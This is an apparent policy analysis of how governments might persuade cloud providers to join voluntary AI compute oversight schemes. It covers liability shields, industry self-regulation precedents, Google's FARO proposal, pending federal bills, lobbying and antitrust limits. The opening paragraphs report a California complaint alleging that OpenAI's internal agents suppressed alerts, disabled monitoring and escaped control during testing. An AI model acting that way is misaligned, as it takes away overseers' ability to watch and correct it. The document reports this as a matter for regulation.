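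According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, the complaint cites OpenAI's own report that agents working inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, and OpenAI's research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified, and pointed to its published technical reports.

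Bonta also accuses OpenAI of disclosing too little. The company allegedly told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, after making only 27 of those incidents public. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the complaint alleges OpenAI then refused to give details of all the incidents. A company watching the case could conclude that publishing less is safer, or that partial disclosure is the most dangerous choice. Legal protection for complete and honest reports would resolve that uncertainty, but it would also make a case like Bonta's harder to prove. A compromise would be to keep the report itself out of court while leaving the state free to prove the same facts from other evidence.

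The potential cost is very uncertain. California wants $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If the court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the penalty would be trivial:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

Californian courts have some freedom in how they count violations. If the court instead counted a million people who saw a misleading statement, an invented number, the total would be:

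1,000,000 × 2 × $2,500 = $5 billion

Ball's shield would not have protected OpenAI from this suit, because the agents were OpenAI's own and the main claim is under a statute. SB 813's original shield covered only injury and property damage claims, so it would not have blocked civil penalties either. The suit could still make developers more interested in legal protection, but they would want a broader shield than legislators have been willing to give.

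### How much a shield could change a cloud company's decision

The value of a shield can be estimated as:

*L* = *q* × *D* × *s*

Here *q* is the chance each year of losing a major lawsuit, *D* is the cost of losing, and *s* is the share of that cost the shield would cover. The cloud company in the earlier example was $70 million a year short of joining, so *L* would have to rise from $20 million to $90 million. The table uses an assumed *D* of $5 billion.

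| Chance of losing a major lawsuit each year | *L* if the shield covers 80% | *L* if the shield covers 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $4m | $1m |
| 0.5% | $20m | $5m |
| 2.25% | $90m | $22.5m |

If suits like California's raised the company's estimate of the risk from 0.5% to 2.25%, a broad shield would be just enough to persuade it, but a narrow one would fall far short. Neither shield would make much difference to a company that put the risk at 0.1%. Protection for reports would reduce *E*, the cost of new exposure, but *E* was only $40 million in the example, and part of it came from leaked secrets, which no legal shield can undo.

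Companies that both rent out compute and develop models, such as Google and Microsoft, have more to fear from lawsuits than CoreWeave does. They would value protection from lawsuits over their models more than protection for their cloud services. A government could offer them that protection on condition that their cloud businesses checked customers and reported large training runs. It would then give up victims' claims against developers in exchange for better oversight of compute, and the moral hazard objection would apply in full.

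## Does a voluntary scheme need a regulator's threat or an outside enforcer?

A voluntary scheme probably needs an outsider to check its members and a penalty for those that fall short. In other industries, programmes without these have attracted members but often done little to change their behaviour. The AI companies' own plans in 2026 include outside auditors but no clear penalties. Congress is considering three bills that would let the government block dangerous models, but they mainly cover AI developers, so a company that only rents out chips has less to fear from them.

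### Why comparing members with outsiders can mislead

The firms that join a programme may already differ from those that stay out, a problem called selection bias. Suppose careful firms cut their pollution by 30% and careless firms by 10%, whether or not they join. If only the careful firms join, members' cuts will be 20 percentage points larger than outsiders', even though the programme has no effect. If instead only the careless firms join, to improve their image, the programme will seem to do harm.

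Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing each firm with its own earlier record. This still fails if a new chief executive decides to clean up the firm and joins the programme as part of the same plan.

The threat of regulation makes it even harder to compare members with outsiders. The threat applies to the whole industry, so both groups may improve equally, and a study comparing them would then find no effect even though the threat had worked.

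### Responsible Care: a programme without penalties

The US Chemical Manufacturers Association created its Responsible Care program in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. All members had to adopt six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices but no pollution targets. Each company assessed its own progress every year and didn't have to have the assessment checked by an outsider.

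King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms, using official pollution reports from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so one pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of product.

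The programme included 130 of these firms in 1990 and 160 by 1996. Members tended to be larger and better known than other chemical firms, and they polluted more than others in the same line of business. The dirtiest firms had the most to gain from joining because membership made them look like other firms.

In the simpler analysis, Responsible Care members improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant, but that second test was based only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that Responsible Care sped up its members' progress, but weaker reason to think it slowed them down.

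The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Progress sped up after 1990, but only among non-members. King and Lenox suggest the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the firms outside it.

The association had not expelled anyone for failing to meet the codes. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Part of the reason was antitrust law, which limits how far competitors can punish each other. Amazon, Microsoft and Google would have the same difficulty if they tried to penalise a smaller cloud rival for skipping customer checks.

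The association later moved towards outside verification. King writes in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation. The more successful ones also often use third parties to check compliance.

### The 33/50 programme: recognition but no promised reward

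The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ran its 33/50 programme from 1991 to 1995. It asked companies to cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. Because the baseline was 1988, cuts made before the programme began counted towards the goal.

About 1,300 companies joined, a minority of those the agency invited. But they produced a large share of the emissions, according to Resources, a magazine on environmental economics. Earlier research reviewed by Innes and Sam (2008) found that larger firms were more likely to join, partly for green marketing and partly because they worried about liability.

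Studies disagree about whether the programme worked:

- Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's voluntary 33/50 Program*, found that participants in the chemical industry reduced their releases by more than non-participants.
- Vidovic and Khanna (2011) looked at individual facilities and found that releases fell, but not because of participation.
- Bi and Khanna (2012) also used facility records, over a longer period, and reached a more favourable conclusion.

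The disagreement arises partly because a parent company could sign up while only some of its plants took part. A study that counts all of the company's plants as participants will mix those that made an effort with those that did not.

The EPA gave participants public recognition and called the programme "enforcement neutral", meaning joining would not affect how it treated a firm. But as described earlier, inspection rates fell for participants and rose for others. So even this programme may have had a hidden reward, which firms might have valued more than the publicity.

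### Customs checks and nuclear reviews

The Customs-Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (C-TPAT), which US customs started after the attacks of September 2001, offers an explicit reward. Importers and carriers that secure their supply chains and let officials check the work can expect fewer inspections and faster processing at the border. Customs can suspend members that fall short.

More than 11,000 companies have joined, and they handle over half of US imports by value. This shows that a government can recruit many firms by offering to save them time. The programme's effect on security is much harder to measure, because terrorist attacks on cargo are so rare. In 2017, the US Government Accountability Office also found that customs' data were too unreliable to show whether members got the promised benefits.

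The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the most encouraging example. American nuclear operators founded it in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, and all of them belong to it. Teams that include staff from other operators inspect each plant and report their findings to its management.

INPO can also turn to a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. King and Lenox report that INPO twice showed the commission its assessment of a plant. The commission then inspected for itself, and in one case ordered a shutdown. The political scientist Joseph Rees, whose research they cite, judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents and called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

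Every operator joined INPO, so selection bias is not a problem, but there are also no non-members to compare them with. Plants might have become safer after Three Mile Island without INPO. Rees's judgement is based on a close study of one industry, which is weaker evidence than a comparison across many firms.

| Programme | Who joined | Did conduct improve? | Reward | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
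| Responsible Care | Larger, better-known and dirtier chemical firms | No faster than among non-members | Better reputation | Expulsion, never used by the time of the study |
| 33/50 | Mostly large polluters | Studies disagree | Recognition; possibly fewer inspections | None |
| C-TPAT | Importers and carriers | Unknown | Fewer inspections promised | Suspension and loss of benefits |
| INPO | All US nuclear operators | Probably | Help from other operators | Referral to a regulator that can close the plant |

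Like the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a compute scheme would have few important members, since three companies have 61% of the cloud market. But nuclear operators faced little competition, so a utility that spent more on safety did not lose customers to a cheaper one. Cloud companies compete for the same large contracts, and no regulator can shut down a data centre for failing to check its customers. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) warns that bad firms may join such schemes for cover, members may shirk their commitments, and outsiders may benefit without joining. Competition gives firms more reason to do each of these things.

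### Google's proposal for a frontier AI regulator

In June 2026, Google proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. Industry would pay for it, a federal agency would supervise it, and its board would combine independent directors with company representatives. Lawfare traces the idea to an April article by one of its contributors, which used the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as a model.

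FINRA is a private body that oversees American brokerage firms. The law requires almost every broker that deals with the public to join, and FINRA can fine or expel its members. Expulsion is a serious threat because it forces a broker to stop dealing with the public.

Google also cites the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets standards for the electricity grid. Those standards were voluntary until 2005, when Congress gave them legal force after a blackout in August 2003 cut off power to about 50 million people. Both of Google's main examples therefore rely on a law that firms cannot avoid by leaving.

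Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) describes what the new organisation's members would do:

1. Each would publish a safety framework, with risk thresholds and security measures, and follow it.
2. An independent auditor would check every year whether the company had followed its framework.
3. Before releasing a substantially new model, the company would declare to the FARO that it had done so.
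4. Once the organisation had adopted technical standards, it could require audits of the models themselves.

Google wants the FARO to enforce its standards and verify companies' practices before they launch frontier models in the United States. But Google doesn't specify any fines or say whether the FARO could block a release. Without that power, the FARO would be more like Responsible Care with auditors than like FINRA.

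Google also proposes to protect companies by limiting auditors to a predefined set of documents, letting companies fix problems before the report is final, and giving the final report to the FARO in confidence. These limits would protect trade secrets, but they would also make it easier for auditors to miss problems that the documents left out. Because the public would not learn which companies had done badly, the FARO could not rely on embarrassment, which the chemical association considered its own best means of pressure.

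A company would become a member if it had developed a frontier model. Google accepts 10^26 FLOP of training compute as a temporary test for whether a model is frontier, but wants to replace it with a test based on what the model can do.

The proposal does not cover compute providers. Oracle and CoreWeave would not have to join because they rented out the chips for a frontier model. Google would be a member because of its own models, but the proposal's duties would not extend to its cloud customers. Leaving out cloud companies loses a useful check, because the FARO would need to know which developers had passed 10^26 FLOP, and a cloud company's billing records could reveal one that had not come forward.

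### What happened to the federal plan

In July, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, called for a similar body. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that his proposed body would examine models before release and could slow the industry if necessary. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had their own plans. All three wanted independent testing and an American-led body, but they disagreed about the US government's role, according to *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026).

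The Trump administration considered putting a self-regulatory body for AI under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees FINRA. The 2005 electricity law gave another agency a similar role, so Fortune (2026) overstates the case when it describes the SEC as the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulators. The laws that give the two agencies these roles were not written for AI, so compulsory membership would probably need a new act of Congress.

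The plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then decided to set up a body without government oversight, as The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September. They tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hope to launch it by early 2027. According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), it would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors, but its enforcement powers are still undefined.

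On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a one-page White House accord on AI safety. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Trump called it "morally binding", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

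The accord originally had no deadlines or penalties. In December, the companies agreed to hire an outside auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of the month. They also promised to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

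Amazon and Microsoft did not sign the accord, although Jeff Bezos and Satya Nadella attended the lunch where the executives agreed to it (Stan, 2026, *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). Their reasons are unclear, but both companies had signed the three sets of commitments described earlier, so they do not object to every such agreement. They are the two largest cloud companies, so a compute scheme without them would miss much of the market.

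### How credible is the threat of a federal law?

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals to regulate frontier AI, but Congress had not passed any of them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models tested and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stricter state laws.

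| Proposal | Main sponsors | Who would test models | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Rep. Lori Trahan | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, liability for models' unintended actions and limits on the pace of development |

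The SAFE AI Act comes closest to regulating compute. It would let the government set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to frontier development. Compute is one of the main inputs, so a regulator could presumably limit how much a developer used for a new model. The developer would have to obey the limit, but the regulator might want the cloud company's records to check compliance.

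These proposals face several obstacles. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. Democrats will control the next Congress, which improves the chances of a strong bill, but Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both houses. Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer, and most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

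The president is not entirely hostile, however. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's current approach to releasing advanced models. The accord also refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations".

For a compute provider, the chance of a federal AI law matters less than the chance of one that covers its own business. Suppose there is a 40% chance that Congress passes a frontier AI law in the next few years, and a 25% chance that such a law would include customer checks. Both numbers are invented. The provider's chance of facing the mandate is then:

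0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1, or 10%

Joining a voluntary scheme cannot lower that chance by more than 10 percentage points. In the earlier example, joining lowered it by 20 points, which was worth $100 million a year to the firm. Here, joining would be worth at most $50 million a year, so the firm would need at least $120 million more to make joining worthwhile, instead of $70 million.

Other threats are more immediate. The November export rule already makes data centres investigate customers with links to China, and Congress may soon require chip tracking through the defence bill. California's SB 53 has bound large developers for nearly a year, though it does not require customer checks. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect California's choices about how to apply the law to affect AI policy elsewhere.

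### Lobbying and election spending

A firm can also reduce the threat of a law by lobbying against it. Meta reported spending about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, on all issues, not just AI. That is tiny compared with its planned capital spending of at least $135 billion in 2026.

In the worked example, joining a compute scheme cost the firm $170 million a year after counting the legal protection it gained. That bought a 20-point reduction in the chance of a mandate, or about $8.5 million per point. A lobbying budget of $26 million would be cheaper per point if it lowered the chance by just over 3 points:

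$26 million ÷ $8.5 million ≈ 3.1

Nobody knows how much a given amount of lobbying changes the chance that a law passes. But the calculation shows why a company that expects its lobbying in Congress to succeed may see little need for a voluntary scheme.

Election spending is larger. Leading the Future, a political fund that supports candidates who favour light regulation, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. By contrast, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards. Hashim and colleagues report that AI spending in the 2028 elections will probably far exceed what the industry spent on the 2026 midterms.

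### Are companies trying to replace the law?

Critics suspect that companies support voluntary schemes to avoid binding rules, as the theory of pre-emptive regulation described earlier predicts. The chemical industry offers some support for this view. The association behind Responsible Care began as a group to protect its members from harmful regulation and remained strongly committed to keeping outsiders from intervening.

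There are similar signs in AI. Basu writes that the White House accord made self-regulation Washington's response to a series of safety failures. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the accord as proof that the companies were already taking responsibility. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* that the public interest needs stronger protection. In its criticism of the FARO paper, Tech Policy Press argues that Google is helping to define which harms count as AI problems.

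The companies reply that they want regulation too. Google's paper calls AI "too important not to regulate, and too important not to regulate well". Mark Zuckerberg, who drafted the White House accord, told reporters it was "a start" and not the only thing the industry would ever do. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called it a start.

The order of events partly supports them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first asked for a body with federal oversight and planned one without it only after the government's effort stalled. OpenAI and Anthropic also supported the Illinois law that requires annual audits.

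But a company can sincerely want a law and still hope to avoid a stricter one. The auditors in Google's proposal would read a predefined set of documents, while the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the company. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the recent positions of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and finds a variety of proposals without clear rules. A company risks little by supporting regulation in general. Its support for a particular bill that could fine it or delay its next model would be much better evidence of what it wants.

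## What package might be enough, and who would lose by it?

To persuade a large cloud company to join, a government would probably need to offer a valuable privilege, impose duties that cost little to meet, and start the scheme only once the company's main rivals had agreed to join. Smaller cloud companies would lose most if the checks cost them as much as they cost Amazon, or if members got first access to scarce chips. Antitrust law also limits how far competitors can arrange such a scheme among themselves.

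### Changing the privilege in the worked example

The cloud company in the earlier example would gain $120 million a year by joining but lose $190 million, so it stays out. Suppose the government offers members an export-licence exemption worth $80 million a year. The table shows the result under different conditions, in millions of dollars a year. As before, *B* is the value of privileges, *L* is legal protection and *R* is the reduced threat of a mandate.

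| Offer | *B* | *L* | *R* | Total gain | Total loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privilege | 0 | 20 | 100 | 120 | 190 | Stays out |
| Exemption that will certainly last | 80 | 20 | 100 | 200 | 190 | Joins |
| Exemption with an even chance of disappearing | 40 | 20 | 100 | 160 | 190 | Stays out |
| Lasting exemption, but rivals have already joined | 80 | 20 | 10 | 110 | 190 | Stays out |
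| Larger privilege, and rivals have already joined | 160 | 20 | 10 | 190 | 190 | Breaks even |

The lasting exemption is enough, but only by $10 million. If the company lost $101 million in sales instead of $90 million, it would stay out. Nobody knows the real figures that accurately, so a sensible offer would also reduce the costs of joining.

An exemption that might disappear is worth less. The company needs to be at least 87.5% sure of keeping it, because 20 + 100 + 0.875 × 80 = 190. If the company had an even chance of losing it, the exemption would have to be worth $140 million. The withdrawal of the Diffusion Rule gives companies good reason to doubt such promises. It may be easier for a government to make a modest promise believable than to make a larger one.

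In the last two rows, the company's rivals have already removed most of the threat of a mandate, so its own membership lowers the chance of one by only 2 percentage points. That reduction is worth $10 million, so the privilege has to be worth $160 million. The privilege must also be limited to members, unlike the chip priority in the GAIN AI Act.

### Starting only when rivals join

A scheme can reduce free-riding by taking effect only when enough firms have joined. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, give a simple example of the problem this solves. Two identical firms each emit 10 units of pollution and earn $100. A regulator wants to cut their total emissions from 20 units to 16, and will tax both firms $4 per unit if they don't do it voluntarily. Their profits, with firm 1's first, are:

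| | Firm 2 joins | Firm 2 stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 joins | $96, $96 | $84, $100 |
| Firm 1 stays out | $100, $84 | $64, $64 |

If firm 1 joins, firm 2 earns more by staying out. Firm 1 would still rather make the whole cut alone and earn $84 than pay the tax and earn $64, so one firm will probably make the whole cut while the other free-rides. Dawson and Segerson find the same pattern with more firms, where some join and the rest free-ride.

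This outcome would be worse for a compute scheme than for a pollution scheme. The pollution regulator gets its 16 units of reduction whichever firm makes them, but a cloud company that stays outside a compute scheme can serve the customers that members refuse.

Suppose the agreement counts only if both firms join. A firm that stays out would trigger the tax on itself and earn $64 instead of $96, so it no longer gains by free-riding. The remaining danger is that neither firm signs because each expects the other to refuse. An independent body could collect the signatures privately and announce them together, so neither firm has to go first.

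*The Design of Voluntary Agreements in Oligopolistic Markets* (Brau and Carraro, 2009) reaches the stronger conclusion that an agreement fails unless it requires a minimum number of members, and that every firm signs once it does. The minimum is needed even though members in the model get more of the benefit than outsiders do. The model has no fixed target for the whole industry, which helps to explain why its results differ from Dawson and Segerson's. Both models assume identical firms, so they are only a rough guide to a market with firms as different as Amazon and CoreWeave.

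The earlier example of five cloud companies shows how the condition could work. Each gained $30 million if all five joined, but a firm that stayed out while the other four joined gained $160 million. If the scheme starts only if all five join, a firm gains nothing by staying out, so it joins.

Keeping all five firms is harder. If one leaves, the other four each gain $180 million and lose $190 million, so they would rather end the scheme. That gives the fifth a reason to stay. But if members also receive a privilege worth $20 million, the remaining four each come out $10 million ahead and may continue without the fifth. The fifth can then leave and collect $160 million instead of the $50 million it gets as a member. A small privilege can therefore make a scheme less stable. To keep the fifth firm, the scheme must either offer a privilege worth at least $130 million or have rules that suspend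 it automatically when a major member leaves.

Requiring every firm to join would also let any one of them block the scheme. A threshold based on market share limits this power. Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle, SpaceX and CoreWeave together have about 70% of the cloud market. If they were the only candidates and the scheme needed firms with 60% of the market, Amazon, Microsoft or Google could each block it alone, but none of the smaller three could. At 50%, only Amazon could. The lower threshold is easier to reach, but the scheme might then start without Microsoft or Google, and customers could avoid the checks by using whichever one had not joined.

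### Rewards for different kinds of firm

Technology firms want different things from the government. In July 2026, Nvidia and 24 other companies, including cloud operators, signed a letter on open-weight models while Washington considered banning Chinese ones. *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (James, 2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign, and that no signatory sold access to a closed frontier model. A single reward for every member would probably be worth a lot to some firms and very little to others.

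A hyperscaler that builds its own models, such as Google or Microsoft, would value permission to equip foreign data centres without a licence for each shipment. It would also want its training-run reports kept secret from rivals. In return, it should report its own large runs on the same terms as its customers do. Otherwise it could subject competing developers to checks that it avoided itself.

A smaller cloud company may have no foreign data centres, so an export exemption could be worthless to it. Cheaper compliance and new customers would help it more. The government could pay for a shared checking service and let approved providers compete for public contracts. Those contracts would help replace any private customers who left because of the checks.

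A chip designer's duty would be to track its chips, and its main fear is losing foreign sales. Faster export approval for tracked chips would address that fear directly. Suppose a designer exports $5 billion of chips a year under licence, the faster process brings its payments forward by 60 days, and it can earn 10% a year on the money:

$5 billion × 0.10 × 60 ÷ 365 ≈ $82 million

If the seller's profit margin on these chips is 50%, it breaks even when tracking drives away about 3.3% of the sales. The offer is therefore attractive only if few foreign buyers object to tracking, or if those buyers' alternatives are much worse.

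### A sample offer to cloud companies

The offer below is an illustration that uses the companies' main objections to earlier proposals.

1. **Narrow duties.** The checks apply when one customer rents enough chips to perform 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at full speed, or about 12,900 H100s. At $2 per chip per hour, that customer would be spending about $56 million. The provider finds out who controls the customer, asks what the job is for, keeps usage records and reports the amount of compute. It does not inspect code or data.
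2. **Confidential reporting.** Reports go to an independent body, and the customer consents to this in its contract. Other cloud companies cannot see them.
3. **Fixed terms.** The duties and privileges last five years. The FLOP threshold can change only on a published schedule.
4. **Notice and appeal.** The government gives 90 days' written notice before removing a member, which can appeal to someone outside the department that made the decision. The member keeps its privileges during the appeal unless there is an emergency.
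5. **Audits.** An outside auditor compares a sample of usage records with bills every year, and checks the provider's own training runs too.
6. **Loss of benefits.** A member that breaks the rules loses its exemption for new shipments, for a period that depends on how serious the breach was. Its existing data centres keep running.
7. **Conditional entry.** The scheme starts once providers with 60% of the cloud market have accepted.

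Five years is a long time in AI, and a government might regret fixing the duties for that long. The schedule for the threshold gives it some flexibility, but it could not add a new duty halfway through without the members' consent, because companies need to be able to trust its promise.

Suppose these terms cut the example company's compliance costs from $60 million to $30 million, its lost sales from $90 million to $45 million and its new exposure from $40 million to $25 million. Its total loss would then fall from $190 million to $100 million. If the company also thinks the $80 million exemption has a 90% chance of lasting, the exemption is worth $72 million to it.

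| Millions of dollars a year | If refusing would stop the scheme | If the scheme would continue without the company |
|---|---|---|
| Privileges, *B* | 72 | 72 |
| Legal protection, *L* | 20 | 20 |
| Reduced threat of a mandate, *R* | 100 | 10 |
| Total gain | 192 | 102 |
| Total loss | 100 | 100 |
| Result of membership | +92 | +2 |

The company has a strong reason to join but barely any reason to stay. If its confidence in the exemption fell from 90% to 80%, the exemption would be worth $64 million and the company would be $6 million better off leaving. Conditional entry helps most at the start. After that the privilege matters most, so a government that used it only to recruit members could lose them within a year or two.

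### The case that such offers entrench the largest firms

The fixed costs of a checking programme weigh most on small providers. A member of the Internet Infrastructure Coalition estimated that set-up would cost $1 million. That would be 2% of a year's revenue for a provider with sales of $50 million, but only about 0.0006% of Amazon's annual cloud revenue of about $175 billion.

Chip priority could do more damage. Suppose hyperscalers order 900,000 chips and smaller providers order 300,000, but Nvidia can make only a million. If it fills the same share of every order, the smaller providers get 250,000. If it serves scheme members first and only the hyperscalers have joined, the smaller providers get 100,000, which is 60% less, and the difference goes to companies that already dominate the market.

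An export exemption causes less harm of this kind, because exempting one company does not prevent another from being exempted, though it still gives members an advantage in foreign markets. Exemptions are therefore a better choice than places in a queue for a scheme meant to protect smaller providers.

Large members may also prefer a scheme with few participants. Brau and Carraro find that signatories can gain by limiting membership, and advise regulators against closed membership. They also show that a compulsory minimum standard can sometimes raise profits across an industry with few firms, by leading the firms to produce about as little as a cartel would. If a compute scheme had this effect, the hyperscalers might welcome it for profit rather than safety, and their customers would pay higher prices.

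Ramzanali is concerned about the hyperscalers' power but still supports customer checks. His proposed federal legislation would combine "know-your-customer" duties with rules that make cloud companies treat customers neutrally, let customers move their data more easily and separate cloud businesses from parts of their parent companies with conflicting interests. Voluntary schemes don't offer this combination, because a company like Amazon would be very unlikely to join one that required it to break itself up.

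### How to protect smaller providers

Tiered duties would spare smaller providers most of the work. A provider with fewer than 12,900 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, could not host a customer large enough to trigger the full checks in the sample offer.

But a complete exemption would leave a gap. The trigger is based on chips running at full speed, while the earlier estimate of 38,000 H100s for a 10^26 FLOP training run was based on 34% utilisation. A developer could rent just under 12,900 chips from each of three providers and reach the threshold without triggering any checks, if its engineers could make training work across all three. Smaller providers should therefore report any customer that rents more than, say, 4,000 chips, so that the independent body can add up each customer's total.

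With open eligibility, any provider that met the published conditions would get the same privileges. This works only if small companies can realistically meet the conditions. A condition such as FedRAMP High, the demanding security standard in the Diffusion Rule, might keep smaller providers out as effectively as a closed list. A less demanding standard for providers that host no frontier models would help.

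A shared compliance service could spread the fixed costs. If 20 small providers used a service that cost $2 million a year, each would pay $100,000. The law would need to specify who was liable when the service approved a front company by mistake, since a provider that remained fully liable might repeat the checks itself.

Governments can also give researchers and start-ups access to public compute, but existing programmes are small. *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) calculates that the main American programme, the National AI Research Resource pilot, provided computing power equal to about 5,000 H100s. Even if every researcher gave up their share, the pilot would take nearly two years to perform 10^26 FLOP at 34% utilisation. Microsoft and Nvidia donate some of the programme's resources, so it does not make researchers independent of the largest firms.

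Europe has spent more. Its EuroHPC programme has a budget of about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027 and gives free access to researchers, and to companies that publish their results. California's SB 53 proposed a public cluster called CalCompute but only set up a commission to study it.

Public compute mainly helps people who use compute, not the small companies that rent it out. A free government cluster could take customers from them. Buying the capacity from smaller approved providers would help both groups, though it would probably cost more than accepting donations.

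### Antitrust limits on acting together

A company that joins only if its rivals do may appear to be making a deal with them. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that restrain trade. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) explains that courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors but condemn a few kinds automatically. These include agreements to limit output, and a joint pause in AI development could count as one.

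A safety motive may not be a defence in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. A company that loses may have to pay three times the damage it caused, so cautious lawyers may advise against even an agreement that a court would probably allow.

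Firms that agree with each other to slow AI development risk being sued. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to do this. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the case centres on 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive called for an industry-wide slowdown and leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed. The subscribers do not object to a company slowing down by itself.

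*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. The case may fail, but a cloud company could reasonably hesitate to announce that it would check its customers on the condition that Amazon and Microsoft did the same.

A compute scheme should be easier to defend under antitrust law than a slowdown, because it need not limit how much compute anyone sells. The risk would grow if members shared a blacklist, exchanged details of their customers or agreed among themselves who got chips first. The government could reduce that risk by making the same offer to each company separately and collecting the replies in private. Each provider would then decide for itself whether to refuse a customer.

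Felstead considers a similar arrangement for pauses, in which each developer signs a separate contract with a shared auditor. It would be more defensible than a direct agreement, but one developer's failed test could still stop another's work. A compute scheme can avoid this problem as long as the independent body does not order every member to turn away the same customer. But that weakens enforcement, because a customer that one member refuses may find another that will accept it.

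The AI companies have asked for a broad exemption from antitrust liability so that they can coordinate a slowdown. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson responded that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations, as Godoy (2026) reports in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, and Hanley and Rao (2026) call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

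Outside experts also mostly oppose an exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) presents the views of antitrust specialists from across the political spectrum. Most thought existing law could handle genuine safety cooperation but wanted the government to issue guidance. One pointed out that industries have long used safety to justify standards that harm competition. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

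Companies can ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a plan. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that getting a letter often takes months, which is too slow when researchers discover an urgent danger. The delay would matter less for a compute scheme that took a year to design. A more serious weakness is that a letter does not stop customers or state governments from suing.

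The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026, would offer more protection by letting companies share information about certain AI dangers, including help with building weapons and loss of human control. Companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and only to address those dangers, and they would have to notify the Department of Justice before coordinating a delay. According to Just Security, smaller developers would have the same protection as large ones. The bill might cover a warning about a dangerous customer, but probably not routine reports of large training runs.

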